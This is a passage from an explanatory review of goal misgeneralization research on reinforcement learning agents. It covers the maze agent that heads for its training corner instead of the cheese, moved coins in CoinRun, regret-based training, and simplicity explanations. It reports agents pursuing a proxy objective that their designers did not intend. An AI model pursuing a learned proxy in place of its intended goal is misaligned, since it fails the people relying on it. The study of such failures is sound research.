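After reaching the top right block, the 5×5 agent still had to find the cheese on one of the free squares there, so going to the corner was not enough. Its training therefore rewarded responding to the cheese's position, at least over the last few steps. In the smallest mazes, the block covers the whole maze, so the cheese could be anywhere. But the agent had never seen cheese far outside the block, and it was unclear how it would respond to cheese there.

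Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes where the cheese was on the way to the corner, because the agent doesn't have to choose between the two there, and mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 block, because those are no different from training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner run together at first and then part at the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported 69.1 per cent for another sample, in a post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.

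The screening removes most of the accidental successes that make CoinRun collection rates hard to interpret. In a maze with a decision square, the cheese is always off the route to the corner, so an agent that went straight to the corner would never touch it. The agent draws its moves at random from the actor's probabilities, so it can still stray into the wrong branch, but a few stray steps will rarely take it all the way to the cheese. The 71.4 per cent is therefore much better evidence of a response to the object than the standard CoinRun agent's 59 per cent, because a blind routine got 55.5 per cent in CoinRun.

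The agent does not simply pursue cheese, either. It failed to reach the cheese in about 1,500 of the 5,239 mazes, although the cheese was in view throughout. In one maze that Turner and colleagues singled out, the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then went to the top right corner.

### Predicting the choice from three distances

The misses could have been random. If the agent chose between the cheese and the corner by something like a weighted coin, no feature of the maze would help to predict the outcome. The team checked this with logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. If *p* is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese and the *x*'s are distances in the maze, the model is

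$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$$

A negative coefficient *b* means that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is larger. The team penalized large coefficients, which tends to push the useless ones to zero. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of the mazes, tested it on the other 20 per cent, and averaged the results over repeated random splits. The baseline for comparison is 71.4 per cent, the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

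Mini and colleagues started with eleven measurements. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors, and one was the cheese's position in the grid. Six of them beat the baseline when used on their own, and the best was right 77.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers put these six into one regression and repeated it over 2,000 random splits, only three had coefficients that kept the same sign throughout. A regression on those three alone was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Over all 5,239 mazes, that would mean about 920 wrong guesses, compared with about 1,500 for the baseline.

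| Distance | Coefficient | Predicted chance of cheese when this distance is one standard deviation above average | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | −1.405 | 49% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 69% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 70% | 81.7% |

The percentages in the third column follow from the coefficients and the intercept of 1.355, assuming the team rescaled each distance by its standard deviation. They must have done something similar, because if −1.405 applied per maze square, the odds of reaching cheese ten squares from the corner would be divided by more than a million, yet the agent reaches most of the cheese. With every distance at its average, the model gives a 79 per cent chance of reaching the cheese.

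The distance from the cheese to the corner where it used to be has the largest effect. The further the cheese is from that corner, the less likely the agent is to go for it, even though these mazes all require a detour. The agent is also less likely to go for the cheese when it is more steps from the decision square, where the routes part. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a negative coefficient too, so of two cheeses requiring the same walk, the agent is more likely to go for the one that is closer in a straight line.

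Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients, which change with the choice of other variables in the regression, and put more weight on their signs. Their table for the six-variable regression lists the coefficient for the last of these distances as +0.523. This looks like a misprint for −0.523, since they write that the sign never changed.

Mini and colleagues take the model's accuracy as evidence that the agent pursues context-dependent goals. Accuracy alone doesn't establish that, because a regression on distances would also have predicted the choices of Amin and Singh's agent, which had a single fixed reward. The evidence for context-dependent goals has to come from *which* distances predict the agent's choices.

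### What a planner should care about

Suppose that the cheese is worth a fixed amount *C* to the agent and the corner a fixed amount *K*, and that each step of delay multiplies either one by a discount γ slightly below 1. At a decision square *m* steps from the cheese and *n* steps from the corner, the agent should go for the cheese if

$$C\gamma^{m} > K\gamma^{n}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m-n < \frac{\ln(C/K)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

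Straight-line distance is not part of this account. If it still affects the agent's behavior when *m* and *n* stay the same, the agent is not a planner of this simple kind.

This is the team's main argument. Turner and colleagues say that the only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began was to check whether straight-line distance had an effect. Shard theory had led them to expect one. During training, the agent collected cheese that was near both in a straight line and along the maze's path, so any cue that went along with nearness could have become a trigger for approaching cheese. Mini and colleagues similarly write that the pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness.

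The agent's sensitivity to step counts is a further difficulty for the planner. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese, keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to set off towards the cheese. By the formula, with a discount of 0.999 per step, the figure from the CoinRun training, cheese worth 10 per cent more than the corner would justify walking up to 95 steps further, so step counts would seldom change the choice. A fixed-goal planner could behave like this agent only if it valued the cheese and the corner almost equally, or discounted delay much more steeply than its training did.

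These edits also address a concern about the step coefficient. An agent that picks its moves partly at random has more chances to go wrong on a long path than on a short one, so it might reach distant cheese less often even if it is just as inclined to go there. In the edited mazes, the team looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese, which doesn't depend on what happens later.

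### How good is the evidence for straight-line distance?

It is the weakest of the three effects. In mazes, cheese that looks close usually is close, and the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two variables move together this closely, a regression has trouble dividing the credit between them. The usual measure of the trouble is the variance inflation factor, which for two variables with correlation *r* is

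$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.886^2} \approx 4.65$$

Values above 4 are a common warning sign. The square root of 4.65 is about 2.2, so each coefficient is more than twice as uncertain as it would be if the distances were unrelated.

However, the team found that the sign of the coefficient held up across random splits of the data and across 200 random selections of the variables. This is reassuring about the calculation, but all those regressions used the same runs of the same agent. Dropping straight-line distance from the three-variable model lowers its accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, or about 37 mazes out of 5,239. When the team ran the agent in a second batch of 10,000 mazes, dropping this variable did not reduce accuracy. This surprised them, because their other findings had carried over to the new batch.

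The team call the evidence for this effect weak. In hand-edited mazes, it is difficult to change how close the cheese looks without also changing the walk to it, and the team describe their few attempts as suggestive but mixed. Regressions on 13 sister agents, with training blocks from 3×3 to 15×15, add only limited support. The coefficient for the apparent distance to the cheese was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one, while the coefficients for the other two distances were negative for all 13.

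Even if the effect is solid, an agent with fixed goals could produce it. The network might be unable to count steps exactly and so estimate the length of a walk partly from how far away the cheese looks. Its choices would then depend on straight-line distance even though its goals did not. The number of steps might also have a nonlinear effect, for instance if the tenth step counted for more than the fortieth. The regression assumes a linear relation between each distance and the log-odds, so straight-line distance, which is correlated with the number of steps, could pick up some of the effect that the step term misses. The finding would therefore be evidence against an *exact* planner with fixed goals, but not against fixed-goal agents in general.

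### The pull of the corner on the cheese

A better argument against the simple planner is that the distance between the cheese and the top-right corner has by far the strongest effect. In one maze from Turner and colleagues, the cheese is near the corner, and the mouse detours four squares to fetch it on its way there. In another, the cheese is far from the corner, and the mouse won't go even two squares out of its way.

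A planner with a fixed value for each goal should be more likely to go to the second cheese, which is half as far to walk. If the corner is also further away, the alternative is worth less. But the mouse is less likely to go to the second cheese, and this comparison does not depend on the doubtful coefficient. Dropping the cheese-to-corner distance from the regression lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, about nine times as much as dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese.

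The agent might have a fixed goal but be bad at noticing cheese in places where it never appeared in training. Behaviour alone can't exclude this, but the team found channels in the middle of the network that track the cheese in many parts of the maze, so information about its location gets at least that far.

The statistics also contain a result, set aside by the team, that favours the simple planner. The mazes have no loops, so any path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner is therefore *m* + *n*, where *m* is the walk from the decision square to the cheese and *n* is the walk from the decision square to the corner. Once *m* is in the regression, adding *m* + *n* amounts to adding *n*. When the team added *m* + *n*, its coefficient was positive (+1.099) and accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, as high as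 with all six variables. The agent is more likely to go for the cheese when the corner is a long walk away, as a planner weighing two discounted goals would be.

Mini and colleagues discount such additions because the sign flips. Taken alone, a longer path between cheese and corner goes with fewer visits to the cheese. But taken alone, the variable also contains *m*, which has the opposite effect, so the sign should be expected to change. In their earlier analysis, Turner and colleagues were similarly puzzled to find that the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner. A reader commented under the post that a mouse put off by a long walk to the cheese should also be put off by a long walk to the corner. Correlated distances may still account for part of this coefficient. Taken together, though, the regressions are consistent with an agent that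 weighs one walk against another and also gives cheese near the old corner more weight than a fixed value would allow, so they should not be read as evidence against planning.

### A utility function that might fit

The team itself offers a rival explanation, in which the agent acts as if it received value on every turn, and more of it the closer it is to the top right corner. Being on the same square as the cheese adds a constant amount, and later value counts for less than earlier value. The calculation leaves out that the level ends when the mouse reaches the cheese.

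Suppose, for illustration, that each turn at distance *d* from the corner is worth 1/(1 + *d*), and that being on the cheese adds 0.8. A mouse that stays in the corner gets 1 per turn. Staying on a cheese three squares from the corner is better, at 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05 per turn, but staying on one nine squares away is worse, at 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. With this fixed utility function, the mouse goes to cheese near the corner and passes cheese far from it, and discounting makes longer walks less attractive. This would also explain why a mouse walks four squares for one cheese but refuses to walk two for another.

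Both well-supported effects fit this account, and only the doubtful one, straight-line distance to the cheese, clearly conflicts with it. The team doubt that a function of this kind would match the agent's choices in detail, but they did not fit one to the data, and they say such models deserve fair consideration.

Their other reply is that a utility function may be a less convenient description. With enough conditions, someone can write one down for nearly any pattern of choices. But if the function has to combine several distances in odd ways, it may be easier to describe the agent as having a tendency towards cheese and a tendency towards the corner, each stronger in situations like the ones where it earned reward. That preference is reasonable, but a regression on the outcomes of runs couldn't show that the network contains two separate tendencies.

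### Changing course within a maze

The team also weakly suspects that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. This would be harder to reconcile with any fixed utility function than a strange mixture of distances would be, because a consistent planner has no reason to turn back halfway.

The formula for the simple planner shows why. Each step from the decision square towards the cheese reduces *m* by one and increases *n* by one, so *m* − *n* falls by two. A planner that favoured the cheese at the decision square therefore favours it more strongly with every step. But because corridors wind, a step along the right path can increase the mouse's straight-line distance from the cheese. If visual closeness contributes to the pull of the cheese, that pull can weaken partway along the path, and the mouse may turn round even though nothing in the maze has changed.

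The regressions can't test this, because they use only one decision square per maze and the outcome of the run. The team's *vector fields* are better suited to it. To draw one, they place the mouse on every free square of a maze, run the network, and combine the probabilities of the moves into an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and its vertical part is the probability of going up minus that of going down. If the agent goes right with probability 0.6, left with 0.1, up with 0.2 and down with 0.1, the arrow is 0.5 to the right and 0.1 upwards. Together, the arrows show what the agent would tend to do from any square, without the noise of individual runs.

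On such a map, a change of priorities would appear as a corridor where the arrows near the decision square point towards the cheese and those further in point back. Arrows that meet head-on are not enough to show conflicting drives, because a network that misjudges distances could also produce them. The team suspect that the shift happens and present these maps as a way to check, but they had not counted cases of it. They have in mind cases like the mouse that came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner, but a planner with the turn-by-turn utility function described above might also walk past a cheese at that distance.

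### Neither the cheese nor the corner

Mini and colleagues mention in a footnote that in some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the top right corner. In one maze they illustrate, it follows a path towards the top right but stops short of the corner. In another, it settles towards the *bottom* right.

Turner and colleagues at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They had expected to find two goals, getting cheese and reaching the corner, and they admit that they recognized this as a mistake only later. They still think the agent has some kind of top right goal, but they no longer describe its behaviour as a combination of just those two goals.

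If the mouse's goal is to reach the corner, it should go all the way there when the route is open, even with no interest in the cheese. Ending up at the bottom right instead looks more like the result of a preference for going right, diverted by the maze's layout. The mouse could also be trying to reach the corner and getting stuck on the way. The examples don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither the paper nor the post reports how often such runs occur, so it isn't clear how much of the agent's behaviour they represent.

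The regressions use whether the mouse reached the cheese as the outcome, so every other ending counts as a miss. The 28.6 per cent of runs without cheese therefore did not all end in the corner. A maze feature that makes the mouse get lost would receive the same negative coefficient as one that makes it prefer the corner, so the statistics describe when the mouse reaches the cheese more fully than what it does otherwise.

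### What people predicted

Before publishing any results, the team posted a description of the 5×5 agent's training and a list of questions, and asked readers to commit to answers. One respondent had already discussed the results with the team, while the others worked from the description.

Several readers predicted the general pattern correctly. The reader who had talked to the team expected the mouse to go to the top right by default and turn aside for cheese within about five squares, perhaps with a sharp cut-off, though the team later found that the effects of distance were fairly smooth. Another thought the mouse would take the shortest path to the cheese in small mazes and head for the top right in large ones, with a sudden switch at some size in between. A third expected it to get stuck in an "awkward" balance between the top right block and the cheese, which resembles what happens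 in some runs that reach neither.

The most detailed forecast included a probability that each distance would matter with the others held constant. The forecaster gave 90 per cent to cheese being more attractive when it is closer to the corner in a straight line, 73 per cent to an effect of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and 70 per cent to an effect of straight-line distance between the two. The coefficients in the three-variable regression have the same order by size. The forecaster gave only 35 per cent to the agent being more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square is close to the corner, and so leaned towards the opposite effect, whose sign later puzzled the team.

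Readers also assigned probabilities to three accounts of the network's internals: a single objective that it plans towards, several goals that different situations activate, and something weirder than either. Four of them gave the single objective 10, 10, 10 and 0.5 per cent, so the absence of one did not surprise them. They disagreed about the rest, with estimates for "something weirder" running from 30 to 99 per cent. These readers had chosen to answer a technical quiz on a forum where shard theory was a familiar topic, and the question itself listed context-dependent goals as an option.

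Shard theory predicted an effect of straight-line distance, but so did the reader who expected a five-square radius. That reader made the bolder forecast that straight-line distance would matter and distance through the maze would not. The reader reasoned that because the network applies the same small filters all over the picture, it might most easily learn to approach nearby cheese wherever it is. Since the effect follows from the network's design as well as from shard theory, it would be weak evidence for one explanation over the other, even if a larger sample confirmed it.

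## How training placement and the choice of learner change the result

Most of the agents described so far trained with their coin or cheese in one spot or one small block. Placing the object more freely during training changes what agents learn, much more in CoinRun than in the mazes. Moving one coin in fifty made a large difference in CoinRun, while maze agents still favoured the old corner even when the cheese appeared over a wide region.

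### A few moved coins in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When 2 per cent of the levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had one, the agent ran past moved coins far less often than when none did. As the share grew further, it did so less often still, but the decline was more gradual.

They also counted failures of skill, meaning deaths and stalls, but on each agent's own training mix of levels, whereas they counted missed coins on levels where every coin was placed at random. The count of deaths and stalls therefore shows how well each agent plays the kind of level it trained on, not how often it dies on the way to an awkwardly placed coin.

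Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent collected 59 per cent of moved coins, even though it never saw one in training. If 2 per cent of its training levels had had moved coins, it would have missed at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 per cent, of the available reward. A potential gain of roughly that size was enough to produce agents that mostly go to the coin.

Those few levels may have a disproportionate effect on training, because PPO learns from individual steps and longer runs contribute more of them. An agent that misses the coin and survives keeps playing until the 1,000-step limit. If an ordinary run takes 100 steps, misses in 0.8 per cent of levels would supply nearly 8 per cent of the agent's experience, most of it at the end wall without reward.

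Shah and colleagues moved most coins a little, whereas Langosco and colleagues had moved a few coins anywhere. Shah's team drew each coin's horizontal position from a stretch at the right-hand end of the level and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 per cent went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

CoinRun's scrolling picture probably helps the agent extrapolate that far. The player is always in the centre, so a coin just ahead looks much the same halfway through a level as near the end. A network that has learned to approach a visible coin near the end can use the same response earlier. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese in an unfamiliar region appears in an unfamiliar part of the picture.

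Shah and colleagues' gridworld agent, which kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, also improved with more varied training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes instead of 25-step ones had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

### Widening the cheese region

In Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed inside a square block, and varied the block's side length from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger blocks did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but performance improved slowly as the block grew. Langosco and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that agents kept using location as a proxy until the block was quite large, because the corner stopped being a reliable guide to the cheese well before that point.

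Even an agent trained with cheese placed within a 15-by-15 block at the top right sometimes went to the top right corner, according to a maze team member's comment on *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent*, a 2023 post by Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner. Mazes are at most 25 squares a side, so a block of that size covers many of them entirely. This agent had therefore often trained with cheese far from the corner, but only in the smaller mazes. In the largest mazes, the cheese was always towards the top right.

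In the block experiment, a larger block makes the corner a worse predictor of the cheese's location, and it also leaves fewer places where the cheese has never been. Either change could explain the improvement, so the curve can't show how rare exceptions to the proxy can be before training stops correcting it. Testing that requires keeping the cheese in the corner in most training mazes and varying the share of exceptions.

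### When average reward tolerates the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in 2025, after working out what to expect. They started from the result in the opening section that ordinary training may settle on the proxy if α, the share of distinguishing levels (those that separate the proxy from the true goal), is no larger than ε, the shortfall in average return at which training can stop.

That result, their Theorem 1, also quantifies the possible shortfall. Let β be the share of distinguishing levels in deployment, and suppose that in each of them some proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than *C*. Then training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than β*C* on average.

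In a small worked example, a mouse trains on 1,000 mazes, 990 with the cheese in the corner and 10 with it elsewhere, so α is 0.01. The cheese is always 20 steps away, and with a discount of 0.999 per step it is worth 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.981. One policy always goes to the cheese, while the other always goes to the corner and stays there, never crossing the moved cheese on its way. In deployment, 95 per cent of mazes have the cheese away from the corner.

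| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in use | Largest shortfall in any maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.971 | 0.049 | 0.981 |

In training, the corner policy's average is 0.0098 below the best. If ε is 0.01, training may stop at this policy, and the mouse then loses about 95 per cent of the available reward once deployed. With *C* set at 0.9, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of more than 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the actual shortfall is 0.932.

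### Why worst-case regret does not

The last column of the table is the basis of Theorem 2. It lists *regret*, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return that the policy gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here θ is a level, π a policy and *V* its expected return. Training can minimize the expected regret under the worst possible mix of levels, instead of maximizing average return over a fixed mix. An adversary, in practice a program that selects levels, searches for the mix where the current policy's regret is highest, and the agent trains on that mix. Against the corner policy, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret would be 0.981 no matter how rare those mazes were in the original set.

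A policy that can see the whole level can in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε under every mix of levels, including the one it meets in use. This bound does not depend on the share α.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find or construct the distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct in those levels, and that the policy sees the whole level. The last assumption holds in Maze but not in CoinRun, where the policy sees only a scrolling window. When part of the level is hidden, there may be no single policy that is optimal in every level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound for the regret that no policy can avoid. This term can be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

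Minimizing regret also differs from maximizing the worst-case return. Every policy scores zero in a maze where the cheese is walled off, so an adversary that looks for low returns keeps choosing such mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such adversaries, about 80 per cent of the stored mazes were unsolvable in most conditions, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, because the best possible return is also zero.

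### The cheese-in-the-corner results

They built a simplified maze game on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly scattered walls. The cheese was usually in the top *left* corner. They varied the share of training mazes with randomly placed cheese, from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. They trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps, then tested it on 256 mazes with randomly placed cheese.

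The regret-based methods stored 4,096 mazes and kept replacing them with ones where the agent's estimated regret was higher. The simpler method could only reuse mazes that the generator had produced. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also edited stored mazes by changing walls and moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits left the cheese where it was, so ACCEL could make many variants of a rare maze with moved cheese only after the generator had produced one.

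| Mazes with the cheese placed at random | Ordinary PPO training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| None | goes to the corner | goes to the corner, unless the edits can move the cheese |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | goes to the corner | depends on the method; the strongest version goes to the cheese throughout |
| 1% | goes to the corner | all versions go to the cheese |
| 10% | goes to the cheese | all versions go to the cheese |

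The agents that failed could still navigate. When they earned a low return for cheese, they reached the corner at a high rate, and they did well in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in each maze, which the strongest version in the table computed exactly with a shortest-path algorithm. That is rarely possible, so the practical alternative is to use the best return the agent has ever achieved in that maze. In a harder game with keys and chests, this estimate was so inaccurate that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, and the estimate understated its regret.

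Agents can shift only partly from pursuing the corner to pursuing the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout, put the cheese on each free square in turn and recorded the agent's return. As the share of training levels with moved cheese rose, agents succeeded over more of the maze, but some still failed to get the cheese when it was in certain positions. An average score can therefore hide the fact that an agent reliably pursues the cheese in only part of the maze.

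Ordinary training needed 10 per cent here, well above the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun. The size of the incentive doesn't explain the difference. When the cheese is moved in 1 per cent of mazes, a policy of going to the corner loses almost 1 per cent of its return. That is slightly more than the CoinRun agent would have lost, but training didn't correct the policy. The threshold therefore depends on the game, and probably on details of training as well.

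Longer training somewhat lowers the share of distinguishing levels needed to stop agents pursuing the proxy. In a variant where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the dish is the proxy, ordinary training needed about 1 per cent of levels to be distinguishing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it beyond 200 million steps, agents trained with 0.1 per cent gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With even fewer distinguishing levels, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training still did not match the performance that most regret-based methods reached within 200 million. This fits Theorem 1 if longer training amounts to a smaller ε.

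### Why location wins

Theorem 1 is not meant to explain why training should favour the proxy over the object, or why the proxy is so often a location. Langosco and colleagues conjecture two reasons, simpler features and more frequent success, which fit some cases better than others.

Frequent success explains well why agents pursue keys, which they pick up before they can open a chest. It explains less well why they go to the end of a CoinRun level or the corner of a maze. In training, reaching those places is the same event as reaching the coin or the cheese, so neither happens more often. In CoinRun, however, the agent has more opportunities to move right than to reach the coin. Every successful agent has to learn to go right while the coin is still off the screen. By the time the coin appears, this habit is already enough to reach it, so the network gains almost nothing by learning to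 respond to coins.

This explanation does not carry over to Maze, where the cheese is visible from the first step. In Maze, the fixed corner instead makes it simpler to find a route, because a network that always heads for the top right only has to work out the route to one square in each maze, while a network that follows the cheese has to be able to work out a route to any square.

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, offers a geometric version of the simplicity argument. A simple policy fixes fewer of the network's weights, so the settings that produce it fill more of the space of possible weights. In three dimensions, for example, fixing one weight leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search from a random starting point is more likely to hit the surface. The post presents this as a guess, without experiments. A commenter suggested that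 the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how much space each solution fills.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, connect the two ideas. They analyse an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all settings of the weights and updates it after each run. After *n* runs, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

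$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

where *G* is the policy's average regret and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with higher regret can win early and lose later. For two policies whose complexities differ by Δλ and whose regrets differ by Δ*G*, the switch comes when *n*/log *n* = Δλ/Δ*G*.

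Suppose that pursuing the cheese is 20 units more complex than going to the corner. If ignoring the cheese results in a regret of 0.1, the learner switches to pursuing it after about 1,460 runs. If mazes with moved cheese are ten times rarer, the regret is only 0.01, and the learner switches after about 19,800 runs. The switch then takes more than thirteen times as long, which would help explain why extra training did so little for agents that saw very few of these mazes.

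Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in an 11-by-11 room without inner walls. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of training episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Next it headed for the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and later it went straight to the cheese. Their estimate of λ rose at each change, as the theory predicts. The agent therefore learned a directional rule first, even though the cheese could be anywhere in most episodes. They have not established that ordinary gradient training follows the same law as the idealized learner, and an empty room makes a directional rule unusually easy.

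A habit that forms early can also slow later learning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fetch one object in 8-by-8 mazes and then retrained many of them on a second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they did when the objects had nothing in common. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that already gives good results leaves little error for training to correct, so other features develop slowly. They studied features of objects, not locations, but an agent that already collects nearly every coin by running right would also leave little error to correct.

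The dish experiments provide the most direct evidence that a proxy's prominence matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network a stack of input grids, one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. When they cut the six to one, agents trained the ordinary way became fairly resistant to pursuing the dish, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies made them much more susceptible. The copies added no information and left the reward unchanged, so the difference must come from what is easy for the network to learn.

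### Was going to the corner ever "equally good"?

Explanations of this kind often treat simplicity as a tie-breaker between policies that earn the maximum reward in training. Turner argued that the 5×5 agent doesn't fit this account, because going to the corner did not maximize its training reward. For example, if the top right block had 15 free squares and the route to the corner crossed five of them, a mouse that went to the corner and stayed there would have collected the cheese in a third of episodes. The trained agent collected it in nearly every episode.

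Turner concluded that the agent had learned several goals rather than a single goal compatible with training, and that some of them would not have maximized reward on their own.

The arithmetic rules out "go to the corner" as a complete description of what the agent learned, but it leaves tie-breaking possible. In training, the policy "head for the top right, and go to the cheese once it is near" collects all the cheese with little or no detour, and so does "go to the cheese wherever it is". The two policies behave differently only when the cheese is far from the block, where the first takes the mouse to the top right. Tie-breaking between them would produce roughly the behaviour that the team observed. Turner's argument does establish that the winning policy has to include some response to cheese, which brings it close to context-dependent drives.

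A reader replied that hardly anyone believes inductive biases only break ties between policies with equal reward. If reward took absolute priority, training would always favor a network that memorized the best action for every training level, and nobody expects that. Inductive biases must therefore do more than break ties. Theorem 1 is consistent with this view, since it allows training to stop at a slightly worse policy, and the formula from Elliott and colleagues quantifies the trade-off between reward and simplicity.

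### Would a stronger learner just go to the cheese?

Commenters on Grietzer and Turner's post disagreed about whether the maze results show something general or only the limits of one weak network. One predicted that as learners improve, describing them as cheese-finders would become simpler and more accurate than describing them as bundles of drives. The commenter proposed testing this with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a model of its environment alongside an actor and a critic.

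The team member who replied did not think the network was too weak. Both it and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer had trained until they got the cheese nearly every time. A colleague's retrained networks of the same design behaved similarly.

Their forecasts for DreamerV3, trained with the cheese in the 5×5 block and tested with it anywhere, were closer than you would expect from the argument. The baseline was the original agent's 69 per cent.

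| Share of cheese collected in the test | Reader | Team member |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | even odds | would be "somewhat surprised" |
| More than 99% | 20% | would be "very surprised" |

Neither the team member nor the reader expected an agent that would always find the cheese. The team member said an agent that used its model to plan while playing would be a substantially different case. The reader replied that DreamerV3 does no tree search during play, and that its actor receives the model's internal state as input.

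A high score for DreamerV3 would be hard to interpret. In the 5×5 setting, the mouse is rewarded for touching the cheese, which can be on any of several squares, so tracking the cheese itself should help a model predict reward. But the actor would still have trained only on mazes with the cheese near the top right, where nothing would penalize a habit of going to that corner first. If DreamerV3 collected nearly all the cheese, that would show that the tendency to go to the corner depends on the learner, but not whether the model, the memory or the more efficient training had removed it.

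The reader also proposed keeping the learner and changing the placement, with cheese in one of two 4×4 blocks, at the top right or the bottom right. The reader expected this agent to collect well over 69 per cent of the cheese in the test, and more than an agent trained with a single 6×6 block. The two blocks would have roughly as many training squares as before (32 against 25), so any improvement would have to come mainly from their arrangement.

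The team member doubted that many such small changes would produce an agent that purely sought cheese, citing the 15×15 agent, which still sometimes went to the corner. But they agreed that scattering 25 cheese squares across the whole maze had a good chance of producing something closer to that. Both views are compatible with the CoinRun result, where the 2 per cent of coins that were moved could appear anywhere in the level.

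The two-block test could help distinguish two place goals from a general tendency to go right, even when the mouse missed the cheese. An agent with two place goals should end up in one of the two right-hand corners, while one with a general rightward tendency might stop anywhere along the right-hand side, depending on the corridors. The team member leaned towards the general tendency, but expected the mouse to finish far to the right and either high or low, which is roughly where two place goals would also take it.

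## Mazes where the agent must choose between objects

A mouse that always found its cheese in one corner could do well by learning to go to that corner. If the rewarded object appears on a random square in every training maze, location doesn't predict reward, and the agent has to rely on something it sees. Several studies trained agents this way and then had them choose between objects. These studies are a useful comparison for the moved-coin and moved-cheese tests because they show what it means for similar networks to pursue an object when they couldn't have learned to go to a fixed location instead.

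### Yellow gem or red line

Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, placed on a random square during training. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). In the earlier version that jbkjr and Langosco describe, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

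When the cheese was moved, the intended choice was clear because the cheese was still in the maze. Here, neither test object had ever earned a reward. Going for the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in training conveyed that.

The agent may also have been unable to see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the game draws each picture at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

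If the two objects disappear independently, both are visible in 40 per cent of levels, only the gem in another 40 per cent, only the line in 10 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. An agent that went to whatever it could see, with no preference between the objects, would reach the gem first in 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 65 per cent of levels. The observed 89 per cent (standard error about 3 points) is well above that, and is roughly what to expect from an agent that takes the gem whenever the gem is visible. But only about 40 of the 102 runs would have shown the agent both objects, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the 89 per cent figure.

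### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

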